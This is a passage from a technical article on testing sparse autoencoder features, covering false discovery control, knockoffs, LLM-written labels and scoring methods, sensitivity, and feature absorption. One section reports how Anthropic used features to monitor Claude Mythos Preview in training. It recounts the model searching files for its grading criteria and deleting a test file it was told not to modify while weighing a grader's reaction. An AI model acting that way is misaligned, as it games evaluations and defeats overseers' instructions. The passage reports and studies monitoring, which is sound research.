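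One remedy is a stricter cutoff. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure ranks the $M$ features from smallest to largest p-value, finds the last one whose p-value is no more than its rank times $q/M$, and accepts it along with every feature ranked before it. This aims to keep the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted features that are false, below $q$. For $q = 0.1$ and 16,384 features, a single feature would need a p-value below about 0.000006 to be accepted on its own. A one-sided rank test needs at least ten prompts in each group to reach that, even if the feature separates the groups perfectly.

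The top-scoring feature from a search also needs testing on fresh prompts, since its score on the original ones is likely to be too high. *Gathered, Not Admitted* gives an example with attention components, which raise the same issue. It used 25 prompts for selection and held out 55. The main effect was slightly larger on the held-out prompts, at 0.057 compared with 0.044, but one secondary result was no longer significant.

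How different the fresh prompts should be depends on the claim. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) selected features by how they responded to several kinds of change to a text, then tested them on new examples of the same changes. In the two rounds reported, 94% and 96% of the responses went in the same direction as before. Of two harder tests that followed, one compared the selected features with random features from the same pool, and the other left an entire kind of change out of the selection. For the "apologies" feature, leaving out a kind could mean searching with apologies between friends and testing on apologies from companies.

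Testing on fresh prompts doesn't help if they share a flaw with the first batch. If the positives are always longer than the negatives in both, a feature that tracks length will score highest in the search and pass the second test too. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, another forum post, used two controls to look for such problems. The features showed no signal on an unrelated dataset about sycophancy, which suggests that they don't separate just any two sets of texts. But the effect vanished when the input included the full conversation along with each response. That makes it hard to call them concealment features, because concealment should be at least as easy to recognise when the question is visible.

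*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) applies the same precautions to a physics model and gives the stages useful names. A feature associated with a concept is a "candidate". It becomes "validated" if it passes tests on new data, including comparisons with matched controls, and "causal" only if an intervention then changes the model's output as expected. The paper fixes the rules for each stage in advance.

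### Model-X knockoffs

A significance test on one feature at a time has another weakness. Features often fire together, so a feature can pass merely because it accompanies the one that carries the information. Model-X knockoffs, a method from statistics, give each feature an artificial rival and test whether the feature is more useful than its rival when all the others are available too. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied it to the small model Pythia-70M and 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each marked positive or negative. The procedure had five steps:

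1. Keep the 512 features with the highest average activation out of 32,768, so that there are many more sentences than features.
2. Generate a knockoff for each feature, without using the positive and negative marks. The knockoff should have the same correlations with the other features as the original does.
3. Train a logistic regression to predict the mark from all 1,024 columns, with an L1 penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful columns towards zero.
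4. Score each feature by $W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$, where $\beta_j$ is the feature's weight and $\tilde\beta_j$ is its knockoff's weight.
5. For any threshold $t$, let $A(t)$ be the number of features that score $t$ or more, and $B(t)$ the number that score $-t$ or less. Select every feature that scores at least $t$, using the smallest $t$ that satisfies

$$\frac{1 + B(t)}{A(t)} \le q.$$

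The last step works because a useless feature is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of features that lose by a wide margin therefore estimates how many won by a wide margin through luck.

For the second step, Enkhbayar used a Gaussian construction. If $X$ holds the activations with their means subtracted and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, the knockoffs are

$$\tilde X = X(I - \Sigma^{-1}S) + UC, \qquad C^\top C = 2S - S\Sigma^{-1}S,$$

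where $U$ is random noise and $S$ is a diagonal matrix. The result has the same covariance matrix as $X$. Each knockoff has the same covariance with the other original features as its own original does, but its covariance with that original is lower by the corresponding entry of $S$. Larger entries make the knockoffs easier to tell apart from the originals.

With $q$ set to 0.1, the threshold was 0.158 and the method selected 129 of the 512 features. This implies that at most 11 features scored below their knockoffs by at least that margin, since (1 + 11)/129 is about 0.09 and a twelfth would raise the ratio above 0.1.

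Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the features carry information about sentiment and 75% are noise or spurious correlations. The 25% figure is plausible if the assumptions hold, but the 75% figure doesn't follow, because the method limits false discoveries without limiting how many real ones it misses. It can also reject a feature that carries sentiment information if other features carry the same information. Enkhbayar reads the five most negative scores as a sign of misleading features, although useless features will produce some negative scores by chance.

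The Gaussian assumption is the main technical worry. The guarantee requires that swapping a feature with its knockoff leaves the joint distribution unchanged. Real activations are never negative and are often exactly zero, while Gaussian knockoffs take a continuous range of values. One of the highest-ranked features fired on only 5% of the inputs, so its knockoff must have had a quite different distribution. The false discovery rate may therefore exceed 10%. Even with perfect knockoffs, the 10% limit would apply to the average over many repetitions, and this experiment used one random seed.

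The first step left out more than 98% of the features, including most of the rare ones, and the reported accuracy of 77.4% was measured on the same sentences that trained the classifier. Selecting a feature also doesn't show what it represents. If negative reviews tended to be longer, the method could select a feature that tracked length. The method is good for shortening a list of candidates, which then need probe prompts of their own.

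### How Anthropic screened features for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic used a reverse search of this kind to monitor a model during training, according to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026. Anthropic started with a list of concepts that included deception, unsafe behaviour and distress. An automated pipeline wrote contrasting pairs of texts for each concept and used them to find matching features. Anthropic then recorded each feature's maximum activation on samples of training transcripts and flagged those in the 99th percentile relative to a calibration set.

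A threshold set this way flags about one in a hundred transcripts that resemble the calibration set. If a behaviour occurs in one transcript in a thousand and the feature for it detects every case, only about 9% of the flagged transcripts will contain the behaviour. With 50 features that fire independently, about 40% of ordinary transcripts would be flagged by at least one.

Anthropic filtered out false alarms after the features had fired, using a Claude-based system that sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters and removed those in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. A tester would otherwise have to think of these near misses in advance. Researchers then read the most concerning clusters. In one, a "strategic manipulation" feature had fired while the model searched the file system for the criteria used to grade its work. Anthropic's description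 of the pipeline doesn't give the share of flagged transcripts that were false alarms.

Reviewing flagged transcripts can't reveal the ones the features missed. In one episode, the model deleted a test file it had been told not to modify. A separate tool that translates activations into sentences repeatedly indicated that the model was considering how a grader would react. Anthropic found no autoencoder feature for awareness of a grader, and suspects the autoencoder may have been too small to learn one.

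## Letting language models write and score the tests

An autoencoder with 16,384 features would need almost two million texts if each feature had a probe set of 120, like the one for "apologies". Researchers therefore have language models write the labels and test them. In July 2024, the research group EleutherAI estimated that doing this for 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000.

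### From activating texts to a label

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025; first version October 2024) describes EleutherAI's pipeline. The team first ran 10 million tokens of web text through a model and recorded where each feature fired. In a Gemma 2 9B autoencoder with about 131,000 features, 15% never fired when the text was in stretches of 256 tokens, compared with 5% for stretches of 1,024 tokens, so a feature that looks dead in short texts may still fire in longer ones.

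Next, they gave Llama 3.1 70B 40 excerpts for each feature, with the active tokens marked and their activations listed underneath, and Llama wrote a short label. The choice of excerpts made a large difference. When given the excerpts with the strongest activations, Llama labeled one feature as the concept of a buffer that separates or protects things. When given excerpts from the whole range of activations, it wrote a wider label that also covered "buff" and "Buffy". The wider label predicted whether the feature fired on new texts with 93% accuracy, compared with 74% for the narrow one.

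A feature for food and leftovers showed the opposite pattern. The label based on the strongest excerpts was 89% accurate, while the one based on the wider sample was a vague phrase about prepositions and articles and was 54% accurate, where guessing would give 50%.

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, trained a language model to write a label from a feature's decoder direction, without using excerpts. Such a label still needs testing against the feature's activations.

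### Simulation, detection, fuzzing and generation

To test a label, the pipeline gives it to a second model, the scorer, which can't see the feature's activations. There are four main methods:

| Method | What the scorer receives | What it returns | What the tester compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The label and a text | A predicted activation for every token | Predicted and real activations |
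| Detection | The label and several texts | Yes or no for each text | The answers and whether the feature fired |
| Fuzzing | The label and texts with some tokens marked | Yes or no for each set of marks | The answers and whether the feature fired on the marked tokens |
| Generation | The label alone | New texts | The feature's activations on these texts and on ordinary ones |

Simulation is the oldest of these. OpenAI researchers introduced it in 2023 for neurons. Its score is the correlation between the real activations $a_i$ and the simulated ones $s_i$ over all tokens $i$:

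$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(s_i-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}}$$

In the invented river sentence, the flood feature had activations of 8.6 on " flooded", 2.0 on the full stop and zero elsewhere. Given the label "floods", a scorer might predict 10 on " flooded" and zero elsewhere, which would give a correlation of 0.97. Given the label "rivers", it might put the 10 on " river" instead, and the correlation would be −0.18. The scale of the predictions doesn't matter, since doubling every $s_i$ leaves $r$ unchanged.

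Detection is a less strict test than fuzzing because the scorer doesn't have to identify where in the text the feature fires. In fuzzing, the scorer judges whether marked tokens are ones where the feature fires. Given the label "rivers", it should accept a mark on " river" and reject one on " by".

Paulo and colleagues found features whose labels scored very differently depending on the method. One feature fired mostly on "is", and its label described verbs that link a subject to more information. It scored 0.9 on fuzzing, because the scorer recognised the marked verbs, but only 0.43 on detection, because the label didn't indicate which of the many sentences with such verbs would activate the feature. The label of a feature for web addresses scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because the scorer could recognise a marked address but couldn't predict which part of it activated the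 feature.

Detection checks whether a label fits texts that activated the feature. Generation starts from the label instead and checks whether texts written to fit it activate the feature. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports a feature that Neuronpedia labels broadly as web development instructions. Texts written from that label did not activate the feature, but texts written from a narrower label, which named the Dart programming language and some of its packages, activated it strongly.

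### Cost, agreement and reliability

Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 texts each, at 2024 prices:

| Method | Llama 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, one token at a time | $18,700 | $219,100 |

The cheaper form of simulation needs the probabilities a model assigns to the tokens in its prompt, which the companies behind the leading closed models did not provide.

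Across 800 labels, fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with simulation scores and 0.73 with detection scores. The correlation between detection and simulation was lower, at 0.44. Paulo and colleagues also had people rate 81 labels. Fuzzing had the highest rank correlation with these ratings, at 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59. They recommend using more than one method because each misses different faults.

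Later work is less favourable to fuzzing. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored the same features repeatedly, changing one part of the pipeline at a time. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features, where 1 means all of it and values near 0 mean almost none. When they reworded the labels for Pythia-160M without changing the meaning, this measure was 0.86 for simulation, 0.82 for detection and only 0.24 for fuzzing.

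A new random sample of activating texts had a larger effect, with the figures falling to −0.02 for simulation and 0.18 for detection. Fuzzing did best, at 0.35. For simulation and detection, the ten highest-scoring features in each of two samples overlapped about as much as expected by chance. This measure is also low when the features have similar true scores, so it doesn't prove that each score is far off. But it does make a single feature's score weak evidence that its label is better than another's. Averages were steadier, with mean detection scores ranging only from 0.655 to 0.688 across four corpora.

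The test items can also contain clues to the answer. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia for 500 GPT-2 Small features. The activating texts were 17-token excerpts, and in 91% of them the strongest activation was on the middle token. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked scored 0.979 in balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on activating and non-activating texts). The language models that had read the labels averaged 0.838.

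Neuronpedia hadn't stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the pipeline's code and inferred which version Neuronpedia had used. If the marks on non-activating texts were placed at random instead, the rule would still score 0.880. There is little sign that the language models used the clue, since they rarely followed it in the few items where it pointed to the wrong answer. The scores may therefore be sound, but a high fuzzing score on these items doesn't by itself show that the label was useful.

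Chen recommends reporting each score beside the best score possible without the label, and repeating the test with labels shuffled between features. In one such comparison, the excerpts began at random points in ordinary text, which removed the clue about position. A simulator with 8 billion parameters scored 0.194 with the real labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones, so its predictions clearly depended on the labels, though they were far from accurate.

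### Close negatives

The feature labelled "apologies" in the earlier example fires only on apologies for being late. A detection test uses 50 texts on which the feature fired and 50 random texts on which it didn't. If 1% of ordinary texts contain an apology, the random texts will include about one apology per two tests on average. A scorer that answers "yes" to every apology will therefore get nearly all 100 texts right, even though the label is much too broad. If the random texts were replaced with apologies for other things, the same scorer would get only half the texts right.

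Paulo and colleagues note that most features fire in less than 0.1% of the data, so randomly chosen negative examples seldom contain even the same word as the positive examples. A test with such negatives can't distinguish a feature that responds to a word everywhere from one that responds to it only in certain contexts.

*Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) addresses this by choosing negative examples that are similar to the texts that activate the feature. These examples are more likely than random ones to prove a broad label wrong, and they exposed biases in existing labelling methods that random negatives had hidden. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* similarly argues for trying to falsify labels about reasoning.

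Ma and colleagues also divide each label into structured components instead of writing a single phrase, which tends to become too broad when a feature has several meanings. For example, the label for a feature that fires on apologies and on Korean text could have a component for each, whereas a single phrase might end up as "polite or foreign language". They revise labels through a tree-based search, in which one candidate can branch into several revised versions. They report that both the structured format and the search improved label quality.

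The autoencoder itself can also be used to find close negatives. Delisle and Tan take texts on which the feature does not fire but a feature with a similar decoder direction does. For each feature, they use up to 50 of these texts, 50 random negatives, and up to 50 activating texts from all four quarters of the activation range. They write labels and test them on texts from separate articles.

*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) proposes a stricter test for cases where several features share a label. Of 722 features labelled by people, 82% shared a label with at least one other, and 101 were labelled "plural nouns". The 82% figure may be lower in a random sample, because many of the features came from the same conceptual area. Some of the 101 also belong to different layers or models, but a detection test could still give the label "plural nouns"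 a high score for every one of them.

McCann's test, which he has not yet run, pairs a feature with others that fire on many of the same texts. The scorer receives one text on which only the first feature fires and another on which only the paired feature fires, and picks the text that fits the label better. If the label describes both features equally well, the expected score is 0.5.

Close negatives have a drawback of their own. The scorer also loses marks when it recognises an apology that the feature has simply missed.

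### FADE

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, combine four measures to find out why a label and a feature don't match. The first, clarity, is a generation test. GPT-4o mini writes texts from the label, and the tester compares the feature's activations on them with its activations on random texts from a corpus. The score is

$$G = |2p - 1|,$$

where $p$ is the chance that a text written from the label activates the feature more than a random text does. If this happens in 90% of pairs, the score is 0.8. If it happens in half of them, the score is 0. The formula printed in the paper doesn't count ties, but with sparse features many pairs tie at zero. Each tie should count as half a win, because otherwise a feature that was silent on every text would get a perfect score of 1.

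The second measure, responsiveness, applies the same formula to natural texts. GPT-4o mini rates each text for whether the concept is absent, partly present or clearly present, and the tester discards the middle group. Purity uses the same ratings to check whether other texts also activate the feature strongly. It ranks the texts by activation and computes the average precision:

$$AP = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\,p_j$$

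Here $r_j$ is the share of concept texts that have appeared by rank $j$, and $p_j$ is the share of texts up to that rank that contain the concept. If the only two concept texts rank first and third, the purity is ½ × 1 + ½ × ⅔, or about 0.83.

The fourth measure, faithfulness, tests whether changing the feature's activation makes the model write about the concept. If $R_0$ is the share of outputs about the concept with the feature set to zero, and $R_{\max}$ is the highest share at any other setting, the score is $(R_{\max} - R_0)/(1 - R_0)$, or zero if no setting raises the share. For example, a rise from 2% to 19% gives a score of 0.17. Puri and colleagues found the same average score for Neuronpedia's labels on the 16,384-feature Gemma Scope autoencoder.

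Different faults produce different patterns of scores. One feature fired on the expression "under someone's belt", but its label was just "belt". Clarity was low because texts about belts didn't activate the feature. Responsiveness and purity were high, probably because the natural texts included few ordinary belts, which helped the label in the same way that random negatives do in a detection test. For another feature, the label captured the main concept, but purity was low because the feature also fired on unrelated things. Puri and colleagues attribute the first mismatch to the label and the second to the feature.

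They also compared two sets of labels on samples of 1,000 features from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B:

| Labels | Width | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | about 16,000 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Puri and colleagues | about 16,000 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Neuronpedia | about 65,000 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Puri and colleagues | about 65,000 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

The new labels scored higher on all three measures at both widths, so some apparent faults in the features were really faults in Neuronpedia's labels. Puri and colleagues had used FADE to refine the prompts for generating their labels, which may explain part of the gain.

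The wider autoencoder scored lower with both sets of labels. Puri and colleagues suspect that its features represent finer concepts, which are harder to describe precisely. Paulo and colleagues, however, had found that wider autoencoders scored higher on their tests. The results may differ because the random negatives used by Paulo and colleagues hid the imprecision of the labels, though the two studies also used different models and labelling methods.

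FADE also shows why one score isn't enough. When Puri and colleagues selected the 10% of Llama 3.1 8B neurons with the best simulation scores, their clarity and responsiveness were only slightly above average, and their purity was below average.

### A bad label, a bad feature or a bad test

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* points out that when a test relies on a label, the interpretability of the feature is hard to separate from the quality of the label and the scoring. The table shows how four faults would affect tests of the label "apologies", assuming the scorer makes no mistakes.

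| Fault | Detection, random negatives | Detection, close negatives | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feature fires only on apologies for lateness | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| The feature misses most apologies, with no pattern | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| The feature fires on all expressions of regret | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| The feature fires on apologies and on Korean text | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The first and third faults are in the label, and a better label would fix them. The second and fourth are arguably in the feature, but they produce the same test results. The tester has to change the label and test again on new texts to tell them apart. In the first case, the label "apologies for lateness" would pass every test. In the second, no narrower label would help, because nothing distinguishes the apologies that activate the feature from those that don't.

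The fourth case depends on what counts as a good feature. The label "apologies or Korean text" would pass every test. Puri and colleagues would accept it, since they allow a feature to represent several unrelated topics as long as the label describes them all. Someone who wanted each feature to represent a single concept would still call the feature bad.

*SAGE* (2025) automates this revision. A language model proposes several labels for a feature, designs a test for each, and revises the labels according to the activations it measures. If one label eventually passes, the earlier ones probably failed because they described the feature poorly. If none passes, the feature may be uninterpretable, or the model may have proposed the wrong kind of label. Paulo and colleagues found a feature whose label scored only 0.6 on detection. The texts that activated it had no simple description, but raising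 its activation made the model under study write words related to reputation.

The test texts may also be flawed. A model asked to write an apology may instead write a sentence about apologies, such as "Saying sorry is important in a relationship", and a working apology feature would not fire on it. The tester can check for this by reading some of the texts on which the feature did not fire.

The scorer can be wrong too. Puri and colleagues compared GPT-4o mini's ratings with those of the larger GPT-4o. The two models gave the same rating to 93% of the texts that GPT-4o rated as lacking the concept and 79% of those it rated as clearly containing it, but only 45% of the partial cases. Delisle and Tan reduced dependence on a single model by having Qwen2.5 32B and Mistral Small 24B each write labels and test the other's.

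*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) isolates the scorer's errors by using 80 artificial features whose correct labels are known. Each feature fires strongly on one kind of text, moderately on another and not at all on a third. The correct label describes this order, while a false label swaps the strong and moderate texts. Any preference for the false label must come from the scoring method. Yes-or-no detection can't distinguish the two labels, because both predict that the feature will fire on the same texts.

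*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* avoids the problem by assessing features without writing labels for them, and *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* does the same when measuring sensitivity. Such tests can show that a feature responds consistently to similar texts, but not that the label on its Neuronpedia page is right.

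## When a feature stays silent on its own concept

A feature that does not activate on texts written from its label may have the wrong label. *SAEExplainer* describes a feature labelled as third-person singular verbs that actually activates on the word "Hates" in film titles. Measuring such a feature's sensitivity requires texts that contain whatever it activates on.

One approach is to search existing text for passages where a feature stays silent on its own concept. Turner, Jermyn and Batson tried this in a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). They had Claude rate passages for relevance to a concept, then checked whether the feature fired on the relevant ones. Individual features often stayed silent on highly relevant passages, perhaps because several features share a broad topic. Anthropic asks readers to treat these notes as preliminary results. The method still depends on a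 description of the concept.

### Measuring sensitivity without a label

Tian, Tian and Hu removed the description in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. For each feature, they followed three steps:

1. Run 2 million tokens of text through the model and collect 15 excerpts on which the feature fires. Ten have the strongest activations, and the other five come from a random draw that favours stronger activations. Each excerpt contains the active token and the ten tokens on either side.
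2. Mark the active tokens and ask GPT-4.1 mini for new texts that keep what the excerpts have in common and vary in the same ways.
3. Run ten of the new texts through the model. The feature's sensitivity is the share on which it fires.

One feature, for example, fired on the word "resource" in programming text. GPT-4.1 mini wrote a line of C with "resource" in a function name, a question about the resource directory in a Python application, and a warning about slow resource allocation. In early trials, when Tian, Tian and Hu added automatically written labels to the prompt, the new texts were less likely to activate the feature. They suspect the labels were too general.

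A feature might stay silent because GPT-4.1 mini had misinterpreted the excerpts, so human annotators also did a blinded check. They saw several real excerpts and one further text, and rated how well that text matched the excerpts.

| Further text | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Written for the feature, but did not activate it | 62 | 79% rated indistinguishable, one text rated unrelated |
| Another real excerpt for the feature | 24 | 83% rated indistinguishable |
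| Written for a different feature | 16 | All rated weakly related or unrelated |

The failed texts therefore resembled the real excerpts about as closely as other real excerpts did. But the samples are small, so the 83% could be anywhere from 64% to 93% by Wilson's formula. Two of the three authors did the annotation, although they didn't know which kind of text they were rating. The check also can't rule out a narrower pattern that both GPT-4.1 mini and the annotators missed. A feature that responded to such a pattern every time would still get a low score.

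Copying from the excerpts would have caused the opposite problem by making the test too easy, but it was uncommon. A new text and an excerpt shared a run of five or more tokens in only 3.1% of comparisons, compared with 3.7% for pairs of real excerpts.

### How common is poor sensitivity?

The main test used a Gemma Scope autoencoder with about 1 million features, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Tian, Tian and Hu sampled 10,000 features, of which 2,061 passed their filters. Most of these scored well. Among the 1,347 whose labels scored at least 0.9 on an automated test, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. The label score was a poor predictor of sensitivity, with a correlation of only 0.24.

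The paper concludes that "many interpretable features have poor sensitivity". In its sample, 82 of 1,347 features did, or about 6%, which most readers wouldn't call many. But the total is large if the sample is representative, because the whole autoencoder would then contain more than 8,000 such features.

Some of the 82 may be included by chance. With ten texts per feature, a feature that fires on 80% of suitable texts would score 0.5 or less about 3% of the time. Eight well-labelled features scored zero, three of them possibly because the new texts opened with the words meant to activate the feature, and the first position is unreliable. The target word came first in 1.5% of all the generated texts and had five or fewer tokens before it in about 30%. Features failed more often when so few tokens came before the target word, but they still fired on most of these texts.

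The filters probably bias the result much more, and in the other direction. A feature had to fire often enough to supply 15 excerpts from 2 million tokens, which excluded rare features. It also had to fire on at least 90% of its own excerpts after Tian, Tian and Hu cut them to about 21 tokens. This second rule did most of the filtering. In their comparison of autoencoders of different widths, it removed 51% of features at a width of 65,000 and 79% at 1 million.

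The second rule reasonably excludes features that need a long context, since their silence on a short text isn't a fault. But it also selects features that have already proved reliable on short texts, which is close to what the test measures. In 112 smaller autoencoders from SAEBench, a public benchmark, filtering raised average sensitivity from 0.830 to 0.983, which implies that the excluded features averaged roughly 0.55. Some of these needed more context and others were unreliable, but the two groups can't be separated using these data. The true share of well-labelled features with poor sensitivity is therefore probably above 6%, by an unknown amount.

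Some evidence suggests that rare features are harder to activate. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) uses a model that writes texts to activate a given direction. The model failed to activate 11% of 512 features in an autoencoder with 131,000, and rarer features were harder to activate. It may not have found the right text for some of them. But among the features that passed Tian, Tian and Hu's filters, frequency had almost no correlation with sensitivity (−0.06).

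### Width, L0 and the cutoff

Average sensitivity fell as autoencoders became wider. In the Gemma Scope set, it was between 0.92 and 0.94 at a width of 65,000, and between 0.85 and 0.87 at 1 million. At a given width, autoencoders with a higher L0 had higher average sensitivity. Both trends remained when Tian, Tian and Hu reweighted the features to give every autoencoder the same mix of frequencies. Sensitivity also fell with width in all seven types of autoencoder they tested from SAEBench. The real fall may be steeper, because the filters removed more features from the wider autoencoders.

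In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern in TopK autoencoders, which keep only the $K$ highest-scoring features. They paraphrased texts on which a feature fired and checked whether the feature still fired. In GPT-2 Small, they varied width and $K$ separately. Raising $K$ from 32 to 128 lowered the average sensitivity of rare features from 0.645 to 0.497, while quadrupling the width changed it by less than two percentage points.

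They trace the loss to features that score just above the cutoff. A paraphrase shifts every feature's score slightly, which can push these features below the cutoff even if the meaning is unchanged. In one case, a feature ranked 128th on the original sentence fell to 155th on the paraphrase and switched off. Among the active features closest to the cutoff, 94% dropped out after paraphrasing, compared with 0.6% of those furthest from it.

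The two studies reached different conclusions about L0, but they measured different things. Huang and colleagues averaged the model's vectors over each text before encoding them, so their figures don't describe activations on individual tokens. Their "rare" features fire between 0.5% and 5% of the time, which would not be rare in Gemma Scope. Gemma Scope also uses JumpReLU, which sets no fixed limit on how many features can fire. Neither study shows that a particular L0 is best for sensitivity in general.

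Huang and colleagues also tried a training penalty that keeps a feature above its nearest competitors when the text is paraphrased. The penalty raised rare-feature sensitivity in GPT-2 Small from 0.467 to 0.555 on texts they had not used to design it, but it made almost no difference in Gemma 2 9B.

### Splitting and absorption

A feature can also fail to fire on some examples of its concept because another feature fires on them instead. The harmless version is splitting, as with the San Francisco feature that became two and then eleven features in wider autoencoders. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a simple case in a Gemma Scope autoencoder, where one feature fires on tokens beginning with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens beginning with a capital "L". Neither covers all words that start with the letter, but each follows a clear rule, so a tester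 who knows about both can combine them.

Related features don't always divide a topic so neatly. In one autoencoder, Ronge and colleagues found five features whose labels were about coffee. They chose groups of words to fit each label. If the features had divided the topic, each should have responded most to the words for its own label, but the activations didn't distinguish the five features.

In absorption, a general feature still fires on most examples of its concept but misses some. Chanin and colleagues studied feature 6510 in a layer-3 autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B. It appears to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It fires on most of these words but not on " short", where feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead.

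Feature 1085 also carries information about the letter. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the direction that a linear probe finds for "starts with S". This is only about a fifth of feature 6510's similarity, but feature 1085 fires about five times as strongly on " short", so the two contribute similar amounts of the probe direction. When Chanin and colleagues prompted the model for the word's first letter and set feature 1085 to zero, the model's preference for "S" dropped far more than when they removed any other feature. When they first took the "starts with S" component out of feature 1085, removing the rest had no significant effect.

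Even a random set of positives might miss the hole in feature 6510, because " short" is one word among thousands.

### Why the sparsity penalty produces the hole

Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the training loss in a simple case. Let $p$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $c$ the direction for the word "short". Both have length 1 and they are perpendicular. The model's vector is $p + c$ on "short" and $p$ on any other S word. Now consider an autoencoder with two features:

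| | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| General feature | $p - \delta c$ | $p$ |
| Specific feature | $c$ | $c + \delta p$ |

The number $\delta$ sets the amount of absorption, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. On an ordinary S word, the general feature has an activation of 1 and the specific one has 0, whatever the value of $\delta$. On "short", the general feature's activation is $(p - \delta c)\cdot(p + c) = 1 - \delta$ and the specific feature's is 1. The reconstruction is

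$$(1-\delta)\,p + (c + \delta p) = p + c,$$

which is exactly right for every $\delta$. Absorption therefore costs nothing in accuracy.

It does reduce the sparsity penalty. If "short" makes up a share $q$ of the tokens and other S words make up a share $r$, the average sum of activations is

$$q(2-\delta) + r.$$

This sum falls as $\delta$ rises, from 0.30 to 0.25 when $q = 0.05$ and $r = 0.20$. An L1 penalty therefore favours complete absorption, where the general feature does not activate on "short". A penalty on the number of active features, as in Gemma Scope, is unchanged by partial absorption, but when $\delta$ reaches 1 it counts one feature instead of two. In a TopK autoencoder, absorption allows another feature to be active, which improves the reconstruction.

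The argument applies only to a hierarchy, where the specific concept never appears without the general one. It also compares only solutions of this form, so it doesn't prove that training will find the absorbed one. Chanin and colleagues tested whether it does by training small autoencoders on artificial data with four known concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the autoencoder learned one clean feature for each. When they changed the data so that one concept appeared only alongside another, the general concept's feature stopped firing whenever the specific concept was present. The features for the two independent concepts were unaffected.

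Real concepts vary in strength, so the hole in a feature's activations may be incomplete. The table shows activations from a second toy experiment, in which the strength of the general concept varied slightly.

| General concept | Specific concept | General feature | Specific feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | absent | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

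Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption. The general feature fires weakly when the strength of the reconstruction needs correcting and switches off when it doesn't. A tester using a threshold of 0 would record a hit in the second and third rows, while one using a threshold of 0.3 would record three misses. In a milder version, the specific concept occurred without the general one 5% of the time, and the general feature's activation fell from 1.00 to 0.67 when both were present.

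*HiPACE* (2026) uses the word "absorption" for a different loss, in which the general direction survives and the specific ones disappear. Suppose $k$ specific concepts from one family are present together, each adding a component of size $\alpha$ to the shared direction. Keeping them separate costs $k$ active features, while using only the shared direction costs one feature and a squared error of $k\alpha^2$. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per feature, the shared direction alone becomes cheaper when

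$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, this threshold is 0.5 for two concepts and about 0.28 for ten. So the sparsity penalty can silence either the general feature or the specific ones, depending on how the concepts occur together.

### Detecting absorption

First letters make a good test because the correct answer is known for every word. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B prompts with a few examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word, and read the features on that word's token. For each letter, their method is:

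1. Train a linear probe to predict the letter from the model's activations.
2. Find the feature that best predicts the letter, then add further features as long as each raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. If there is more than one, the letter has split.
3. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the chosen features are silent.
4. On each of these words, estimate how much removing each active feature would lower the model's score for the correct letter relative to the average for the other letters.
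5. Count the word as absorbed if the feature with the largest effect leads the next one by at least 1.0 and has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the probe classifies correctly. The count excludes ordinary splitting, so if a lowercase "l" feature doesn't fire on "London" but a capital "L" feature does, the word isn't counted as absorbed.

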